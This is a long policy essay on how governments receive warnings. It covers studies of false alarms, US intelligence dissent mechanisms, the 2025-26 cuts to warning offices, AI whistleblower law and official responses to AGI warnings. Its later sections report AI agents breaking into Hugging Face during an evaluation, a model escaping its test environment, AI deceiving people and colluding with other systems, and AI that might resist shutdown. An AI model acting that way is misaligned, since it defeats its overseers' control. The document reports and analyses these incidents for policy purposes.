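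In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur judged 18 warnings valid and 13 false. According to a review of the same title in *Resources*, warnings were more often valid when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a citizens' group. The same was true of warnings that appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares. The amount of publicity was unrelated to validity, and warnings that journalists or sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest.

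The first result partly supports Clarke and Eddy's emphasis on experts with data. Mazur's valid warnings tended to begin as routine science, so the result also counts against using their image of the warner as a campaigner to judge accuracy. But there are only 31 cases, and there are important exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made DDT notorious, wrote as a journalist and citizen soon after two other widely reported scares. Lawless also chose issues that had already become public controversies, so Mazur's figures don't show that more than half of all warnings are true.

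Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms on which governments had acted. They and a colleague collected 88 alleged cases, but accepted a case only if the authorities had imposed some measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

Hansen and Tickner found that only four of the 88 cases they reviewed were false alarms: the swine flu of 1976, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn against a blight that did not return. Another 28 were real risks, and in 32 the evidence was still uncertain. In 11 cases no regulation had followed the alarm. The other 13 involved either a trade-off between two risks or a critic who had considered only part of the danger. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced, because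 they are rare compared with real dangers that governments neglected.

Hansen and Tickner's figures do not support so strong a conclusion. The 32 undecided cases could prove to be real dangers or false alarms. The 11 unregulated alarms include the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. A count that leaves out such alarms can show how often governments regulate because of a false alarm, but not how often people raise one. Hansen and Tickner also had no comparable count of neglected dangers.

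In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox argued that the original version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), used criteria that could classify even nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating a claimed statistical association as proof of cause. If so, the study would have found few false alarms even if there were many.

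Researchers do not agree on which warnings were false. In 1959 Americans were alarmed by reports that cranberries contained a herbicide that might cause cancer. Resources counts this as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. They also found few similarities in when and why people came to believe in the danger across their four confirmed false alarms.

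## Institutional devices for bringing dissenting warnings forward

A warner's character is a poor guide to whether a warning is true, so governments have also tried to get dissenting warnings to someone who can judge them. In September 2023, Israel's devil's advocate could write directly to ministers, but nobody had to act on what he wrote. The United States has tried more of these devices than any other country with a public record. The devices differ in who may use them, whom they reach and whether anyone has to reply.

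| Device | Who may use it | Whom it reaches | Reply owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent Channel, since 1971 | State Department employees who are US citizens | The secretary of state and a few senior officials | Acknowledgement in 2 working days, answer in 30 to 60 |
| Recorded dissent in a joint estimate | Any intelligence agency taking part | Every reader of the estimate | None |
| Team B, 1976 | Outside experts chosen for the exercise | The CIA director and a presidential advisory board | None |
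| CIA Red Cell, since 2001 | Analysts assigned to it | Senior officials | None |
| Alternative analysis, required since 2004 | Analysts whom their agencies assign | Readers of the main analysis | None |
| Ombudsman, required since 2004 | Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure | The ombudsman | Advice, arbitration or a recommendation |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning, 1979 to 2011 | One senior officer with a small staff | Intelligence chiefs and policymakers | None |
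| Forecasting tournaments | Volunteers or analysts | Whoever commissions the questions | None, but organisers score every forecast |

### The Dissent Channel

In 1970 a group of American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. President Nixon telephoned a senior State Department official to demand that he fire them all. The department kept them, and in February 1971 it gave its officers a formal right to dissent. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, complained that the first procedures did not oblige the department to act on a dissent, according to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for distributing and answering dissents.

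The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's “Dissent Channel”* (2017) describes the deadlines and the ban on reprisals. Under the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, supervisors may not penalize anyone in a performance evaluation for using the channel. But only US citizens may use it. In 2017 the department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees and 50,400 locally employed staff, most of them foreign nationals. Many of the local staff know their countries better than the diplomats do.

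State Department employees have used the Dissent Channel sparingly. The department's files hold 404 messages from 1972 to 2017, or almost nine a year, with a record 33 in 1977. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reports that Alfred Atherton, as director general of the Foreign Service, suggested that declining use might mean the system was working, because officers could express their views in other ways. The count doesn't show whether he was right, since employees who were afraid to dissent would also send few messages.

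The Congressional Research Service found that dissent messages that became public had rarely changed policy. In 1971 diplomats in Dhaka, led by Archer Blood, protested against American silence about mass killings in East Pakistan. The Nixon administration kept its policy and had Blood recalled to Washington. Dissents on Iraq in 2003, Syria in 2016 and the 2017 travel ban also appear to have changed nothing, though nearly 1,000 people reportedly signed the one on the travel ban. The one apparent success is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement.

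Berndt and Holzer are more positive, and say that messages often prompt a review or change the timing of a policy. But Holzer used to oversee the channel, and outsiders cannot check their recent examples because they are still classified. The public messages are also a biased sample, because authors who have lost the argument have more reason to leak.

Most messages sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel object to a policy and do not predict a disaster. The best-known exception is from 13 July 2021, when 23 American diplomats in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops withdrew, and urged the department to speed up evacuations. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read the message and later told senators that he had factored it into his actions. Kabul fell 23 working days after the diplomats sent it, before even the shorter deadline for a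 full reply had passed. Because its reply deadlines are six to twelve weeks, the channel suits strategic warning much better than tactical warning.

### Dissents in joint estimates

When American intelligence agencies write a joint estimate, an agency that disagrees can have its view printed in the text. Supervisors can't block the dissent before it reaches readers, as they could a private memo. But readers still have to decide who is right. The State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear program in 2002 was correct but made little difference. Around 1960, the Air Force argued in dissents that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than other agencies expected, and it was badly wrong.

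The right to dissent also belongs to agencies rather than individuals. In the late summer of 1962, CIA director John McCone suspected that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He cabled his suspicions to headquarters from his honeymoon in France, but the intelligence estimate of 19 September still judged a deployment unlikely, and his deputy did not forward the cables to the White House. American aircraft photographed the missiles in October.

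### Team A and Team B

The most ambitious attempt at organised disagreement took place in 1976. Critics outside the government thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some grounds, because in the 1960s the agency had repeatedly predicted fewer missiles than the Soviets went on to build. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a competing assessment. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

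Three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, received the same secret evidence as the government's analysts, Team A. Two panels studied Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, chaired the third panel, whose members already believed that the official estimates understated the Soviet threat. They concluded that the analysts had counted weapons without considering their purpose, and had assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They believed the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

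Team B's criticism of method was fair, and Israeli analysts had made a similar mistake about Sadat three years earlier. But Team B's forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was about 235. When it found no evidence of an advanced Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that one might exist anyway. The CIA's analysts reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002.

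Someone leaked the findings to the press around the time of the 1976 presidential election, and opponents of arms control used them for years. In 1978 the Senate intelligence committee criticised the choice of members, who represented only one side of the debate. Pipes defended the exercise as a necessary corrective. But a panel whose members already agree can show only how strong their case is. If Bush had also appointed a panel of experts who thought the estimates too alarming, policymakers would have learned the range of conclusions the same evidence could support.

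### Official sceptics since 2001

George Tenet set up the CIA's Red Cell within days of the 11 September attacks. Its analysts write short papers meant to provoke thought, and each carries a notice saying so. In a February 2010 paper, which WikiLeaks published, they asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The notice lets analysts be wrong without embarrassing the agency, but it also lets readers treat a paper as an interesting exercise. Nobody outside the CIA can say how often the Red Cell has been right, because most of its papers are secret.

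The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires the director of national intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate", and to give analysts an ombudsman they can approach about bias or political pressure. The ombudsman can advise and arbitrate but cannot change an assessment. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported that analysts had applied different standards to Russian and Chinese interference in the 2020 election. He had investigated complaints from analysts, as Congress intended, but finished two months after the vote.

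The National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post created in 1979, could issue warnings that other analysts did not support. Charles Allen did so on 25 July 1990, when he put the chance of an Iraqi military operation against Kuwait at better than 60 per cent. The post gave him a clear duty to warn and good access to policymakers, but most senior officials still preferred the assurances of Arab leaders that Saddam Hussein was bluffing, and Iraq invaded on 2 August.

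James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning in 2011. The argument was that warning is every analyst's job, and that a specialist office lets everyone else neglect it. But Proctor notes that analysts normally look for the most likely explanation, whereas warning requires attention to unlikely possibilities. An analyst who is good at finding likely explanations may be too ready to dismiss unlikely dangers.

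### What experiments have found

Laboratory research supports Betts's suspicion that people discount a devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been assigned to disagree. The other members either did not know what the assigned advocate really thought, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate believed it. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than the advocate did in any of these conditions. In a related experiment, an assigned advocate prompted people to think of further arguments for their original opinion.

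Assigned critics can still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments found that people made better decisions when someone criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere critic, so both results can be right. A government cannot order sincere dissent, only avoid punishing it. Both sets of experiments measured how well people handled a problem in a laboratory, and an intelligence service that hears the same official critic every week may well respond differently.

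Agencies have also adopted "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures for checking one's reasoning. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations, marks which evidence contradicts each, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known correct answer. Analysts who had just been trained in the technique and used it were slightly less accurate than untrained analysts who worked as they liked.

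A statistical correction helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. The experiment involved only 50 people and one artificial problem, so it cannot show that the technique never works, but agencies had been teaching it for years with very little evidence that it worked.

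Intelligence forecasts are often better than the famous failures suggest. Mandel and Alan Barnes, in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would occur from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than their wording implied.

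A disastrous surprise can still happen despite such a record, because routine forecasts vastly outnumber the few about unprecedented events. Even so, the finding is evidence against any claim that officials should generally distrust their analysts, and it suggests that those analysts could state their warnings more firmly.

Forecasting tournaments test people in the same way but in advance. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran one in which university teams competed to predict world events. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues led the winning team. They found in data from the first two years that training in probability and working in groups made forecasters more accurate, and that putting the top 2 per cent together in their own teams improved accuracy further.

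Unlike the other devices in the table, forecasting tournaments record false alarms as carefully as successes, so a junior analyst with a good score has evidence to show a sceptical general. However, organisers need questions that will have clear answers within a year or so, and somebody has to think of them. Few people would have asked in early 2001 whether hijackers would fly airliners into buildings. Organisers also cannot judge a forecaster who gives a rare catastrophe a 3 per cent chance until many similar questions have been settled.

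### Closures and dismissals in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has closed or reduced several American bodies responsible for warning and long-range assessment. Most of the changes were at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies and contains the National Intelligence Council, the group that writes their joint estimates.

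In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, Michael Collins, and his deputy. The council had recently judged that Venezuela's government probably did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua, which undercut the administration's legal argument for deporting alleged members. Gabbard's office describes the dismissals as the removal of "politicized leadership". In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two months after the agency's preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him. Neither case proves that an unwelcome assessment was the reason, but other analysts could easily conclude that it was.

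Gabbard also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the report *Global Trends* every four years about dangers decades ahead. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of violating professional standards in its 2025 draft to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". KION pointed out that ODNI provided no evidence for this. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says former officials drew attention to the report's treatment of climate change. If the draft broke professional standards, that was a reason to rewrite it. Disagreement with current priorities is a much weaker objection, because long-range warnings have little use if they never conflict with those priorities.

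The same reorganisation absorbed three specialist centres, including one for weapons proliferation and biological threats, on the grounds that the National Intelligence Council already covered their subjects. It also moved the programs of the National Intelligence University, where Proctor did the research on warning, to another institution. IARPA was told to focus on near-term problems. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the office had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and would keep about 1,300.

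Some of this may have removed duplication. Critics had called ODNI bloated long before 2025, and Betts would hardly expect a larger bureaucracy to prevent surprises. The further upheaval of 2026 is harder to defend on those grounds. Gabbard resigned in June, and within a week an acting director, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 people (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as the permanent director on 28 July (Roll Call, 2026, *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence*).

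The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, and joint assessments are where agencies record their disagreements. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA had resumed some of this work in recent months. A fuller text of their report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, includes the CIA's statement that it "participates fully". It also cites two former officials and one serving official who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views. The officials did not name the topics, so readers cannot tell which warnings are missing. A bipartisan group of former officials at Stanford's Hoover Institution is drawing up plans to rebuild the agencies under the next administration.

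The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which looked 20 to 30 years ahead, also closed for a time. Hegseth ordered its "disestablishment" on 13 March 2025, in a memo that Breaking Defense obtained (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). His spokesman said the Pentagon would rebuild the office to fit its current priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). The office has since returned with a smaller budget, according to the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment*.

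The Dissent Channel still exists, and the State Department's manual still refers to it, but orientation for new employees no longer mentions it, according to Raw Story's December 2025 summary of a New York Times report. Employees who dissent have also lost some protection, because the administration restricted the power of the department's appeals board to challenge dismissals (Heckman, 2026, *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*).

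AFSA, the diplomats' union, surveyed its members in August and September 2026 and received 1,061 responses. In its report *Trust is Gone* (2026), some members describe pressure to make reports from abroad match Washington's political views, and say that unwelcome news goes unreported. The union opposes the administration's changes, and its angriest members may have been the most likely to reply. Who replied would not affect the union's estimate that the senior ranks shrank from about 1,200 to 725 between January 2025 and October 2026. Many of those who left were the people best placed to tell an ambassador that a junior officer's warning deserved attention.

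### Protection for staff of AI companies

Governments depend on private employees for warnings about some dangers, including those from artificial intelligence, whose developers see their systems first. Ordinary American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a breach of the law, but a dangerous AI system may be legal. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

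California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to investigate.

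The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors every quarter. On paper, this duty to reply is stronger than the one owed to diplomats. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else has to go through a colleague on the safety staff or rely on weaker laws. The act also does not protect disclosures to journalists.

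Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend to contractors and former employees. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It too protects people who report violations, but not those who report a danger the rules did not foresee.

### A warning office in the White House

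Clarke and Eddy want the United States to create a National Warning Office within the Executive Office of the President. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke proposes giving it a broad, deliberately vague mandate to look for disasters that no part of the government is dealing with. The office would leave ongoing problems such as obesity to others. It would also encourage departments to tolerate dissent and train a small group of people from every cabinet agency to recognise early signs and share them.

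A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, argues that an intelligence officer's job ends with the warning and a policymaker's begins with the decision, and that nobody is responsible for getting from one to the other. The officer proposes making a named official responsible for that step. The proposal addresses a real gap. In the summer of 2001, a White House office with this duty could have asked the FAA what it would do about a suicide hijacking, a question that no agency saw as its job to ask.

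Clarke and Eddy's proposed White House warning office would need the power to require an answer, which the proposal does not clearly give it. Clarke worked in the White House in the summer of 2001 and could not get a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda until September. Charles Allen was the national intelligence officer for warning in 1990, yet senior officials discounted his warning that Iraq would invade Kuwait. The office would also receive many more false warnings than true ones, and the scores from Clarke and Eddy's coefficient depend too much on the user to separate them.

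Presidents can also neglect an office they dislike. In 2022, after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by mid-2025 it had almost no staff. An office for dangers that have never happened would have fewer defenders than one for pandemics.

A small warning office would still be cheap, and it could keep a dated list of every serious warning it received, with the reply and the eventual outcome, including dismissed warnings that came to nothing. No existing body keeps such a list. After ten or twenty years, officials would have some idea of how often such warnings are true.

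## How governments have received warnings about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. People who warn about it predict quite different harms, and a government can accept one prediction while rejecting another.

Some warn of cyberattacks in which AI finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Others expect AI to help people with little training make biological or chemical weapons, or to replace workers faster than they can find new jobs. Some also worry that the race to build AGI could tempt companies to skimp on safety and governments to attack a rival that seems about to win. Officials have dealt with hackers, weapons programs, unemployment and arms races before, but they have never dealt with the most novel threat, loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people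 cannot readily stop them.

### From the 2023 statements to RAND's testimony

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

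Governments responded fairly quickly. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025.

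Two months later Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers. He warned that AGI might give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left its enemy unable to retaliate. It might also shift the balance of power more gradually, teach non-experts to build dangerous weapons, or resist being switched off. The race to build AGI might start a war, even if governments were wrong about how close their rivals were to building it.

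Mitre called AGI plausible but gave no date or probability. In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre recommended that the government learn more about the technology, experiment with it, and prepare plans for a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. Writing such plans would take few resources, so they would be justified even if neither event was very likely.

The Pentagon wrote in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. The quotation appears in Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues' *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The Pentagon had compared the two risks, though we can't tell from one sentence how carefully it did so.

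### Cyber capabilities and the June 2026 order

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos exposed serious flaws in widely used software. This warning was much easier for officials to accept than a forecast about AGI, because programmers could inspect the flaws themselves.

The White House prepared an order on testing top AI models before release and invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, raised concerns about the order's effect on the industry. Trump cancelled the event. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

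On 2 June, Trump signed an AI executive order that was weaker than its draft. The draft had asked companies for 90 days' access to a model before its release, and the final order asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that participation was voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) concluded that the order let the White House postpone a decision on binding rules.

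In a national security memo that month, the administration told agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). It had therefore accepted part of the warning about cyberattacks. It wanted to see new models early but was not willing to delay a company that refused to show them.

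### The July break-in and the calls to slow down

In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute soon published reports on their own incidents, and WIRED reported that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that safety researchers had known in theory that AI could hack without human help, deceive people and collude with other AI systems, and that the incidents showed these abilities in practice. But they also ask what the test instructions said, since badly written instructions could explain some of the behaviour.

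Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation. The White House worked with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, and lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The federal centre that tests AI models also had no permanent head. Its head, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months in the job, without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

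That summer more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI.

In September the warnings became more extreme. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Constantin (2026) collects these statements in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

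On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that "in 6–12 months" a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down was worth the drawbacks and asked for government help with international coordination.

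Unlike most people who warn about AGI, Amodei specified a mechanism and a time period. However, his warning was about what agents could do, so a year without an incident would not prove it wrong.

### The Trump administration's replies

When reporters asked Trump about human extinction on 10 September, he said of such concerns, "No, I don't have any," and added that he was worried about losing to China. Four days later he wrote that the idea of AI seizing power and wiping out humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports that he claimed the administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him that there was too much alarm.

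Trump asked why business leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to growing competition from open-source AI (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Officials are right to consider whether people who give warnings stand to gain from them, and strict rules might well hurt small competitors more than Anthropic or OpenAI. But a commercial motive does not explain why Coxon gave up a job, and it does not affect whether agents could do what Amodei described.

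The president's posts reflected only part of his government's position. According to The Atlantic, as reported in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed open to regulation, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, opposed it. The government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, so it was willing to intervene in at least one case.

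In August officials finished the testing framework that the June order called for. They had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Around the end of October they declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit group that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of the tests could help attackers or let companies prepare for specific questions. But when a framework is voluntary and secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is demanding or whether companies follow it.

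On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

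The same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026; Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This could get test results to the president faster, but it also makes it easier for political staff to influence what the testers report.

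### Congress and the states

Congress had not passed a general law on advanced AI by December 2026. That month, Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

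The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to what the laboratory staff asked for. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which would be too late if Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right.

Lawmakers have made more progress on a narrower danger. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omitted a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

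States have gone further. California's frontier AI act counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects some whistleblowers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a group of Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The courts have not ruled on that claim. A ruling against OpenAI would give every developer a financial reason to take similar warnings seriously, regardless of the president's views.

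### Britain and the European Union

Britain responded to the warnings of 2023 by creating an institute to test advanced models. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, gave the government its own experts, so ministers did not have to rely on companies' descriptions of their products. But the government had no general power to make companies submit their models for testing. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before winning the 2024 election but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

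The European Union has included the warning about loss of control in its AI regulation. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An official code of practice lists four of these: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies may comply with the act without following the code. The act does not cover military uses.

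In September 2026, ahead of a planned meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the EU called for global rules on AI. European law applies to American companies that sell models in Europe, but it cannot control how fast research proceeds in California or Beijing.

### What national security practitioners think

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people who work on national security about their own views, and IST released the results in September 2026. They invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the American government or still did, and those who had served had a median of ten years' experience. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and intelligence leaders.

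IST found respondents through its professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and offered each respondent $150. The Future of Life Institute supported and partnered in the survey. That charity organised the 2023 letter and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Four researchers wrote the report and take sole responsibility for its analysis. The funding is a good reason to check the wording and the summaries closely, though it does not make the answers wrong.

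The median respondent expected systems resembling AGI to arrive in 2032. The median probability given for AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one of the researchers said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. That is an overstatement, because at least half of those who answered put the probability at 33 per cent or less.

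It is also unclear what kind of loss of control respondents had in mind. An AI system could be "outside human control" for a few hours during a test, as happened that July, or permanently. Respondents thought catastrophe much less likely. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Many therefore seem to have expected some loss of control that people would survive.

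The survey's most quoted result is that 61 per cent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept, but this covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Of those, 45 per cent chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit, and 16 per cent chose the same range. About 25 of the 111 respondents therefore clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit, yet according to an appendix heading, "most experts" did.

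The report also states that respondents "were clear" that no institutional mechanism exists to act on a warning sign of lost control. This conclusion comes from optional written comments, and the detailed results attribute it to "a smaller but insistent group" without giving a number. On a related question, respondents chose the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats from a list, and 59 per cent chose speed of response and 48 per cent chose legal and regulatory frameworks.

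The claim is nearly right about the federal government. Officials can act against a particular system, as they did when they banned an Anthropic model, but no published federal rule specifies what evidence counts as a warning sign, who judges it, or what action must follow.

The survey cannot show what American security officials in general believe. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to be in IST's networks and to spend up to 50 minutes on its questions, and 85 per cent of respondents already worked on AI risks or opportunities. A larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias, although the foreword suggests that the sample size guarded against it. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the results are also weak evidence about other governments.

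The survey also cannot show that the respondents are right. IST notes that their dates for AGI are close to those of professional forecasters, and treats this as a sign of a real leap in capability. However, people who follow AI policy read those forecasts, so the two groups' estimates are probably not independent. The survey is better evidence that dozens of experienced people in and around the American government took loss of control seriously before the July incidents.

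### Which warnings have come true

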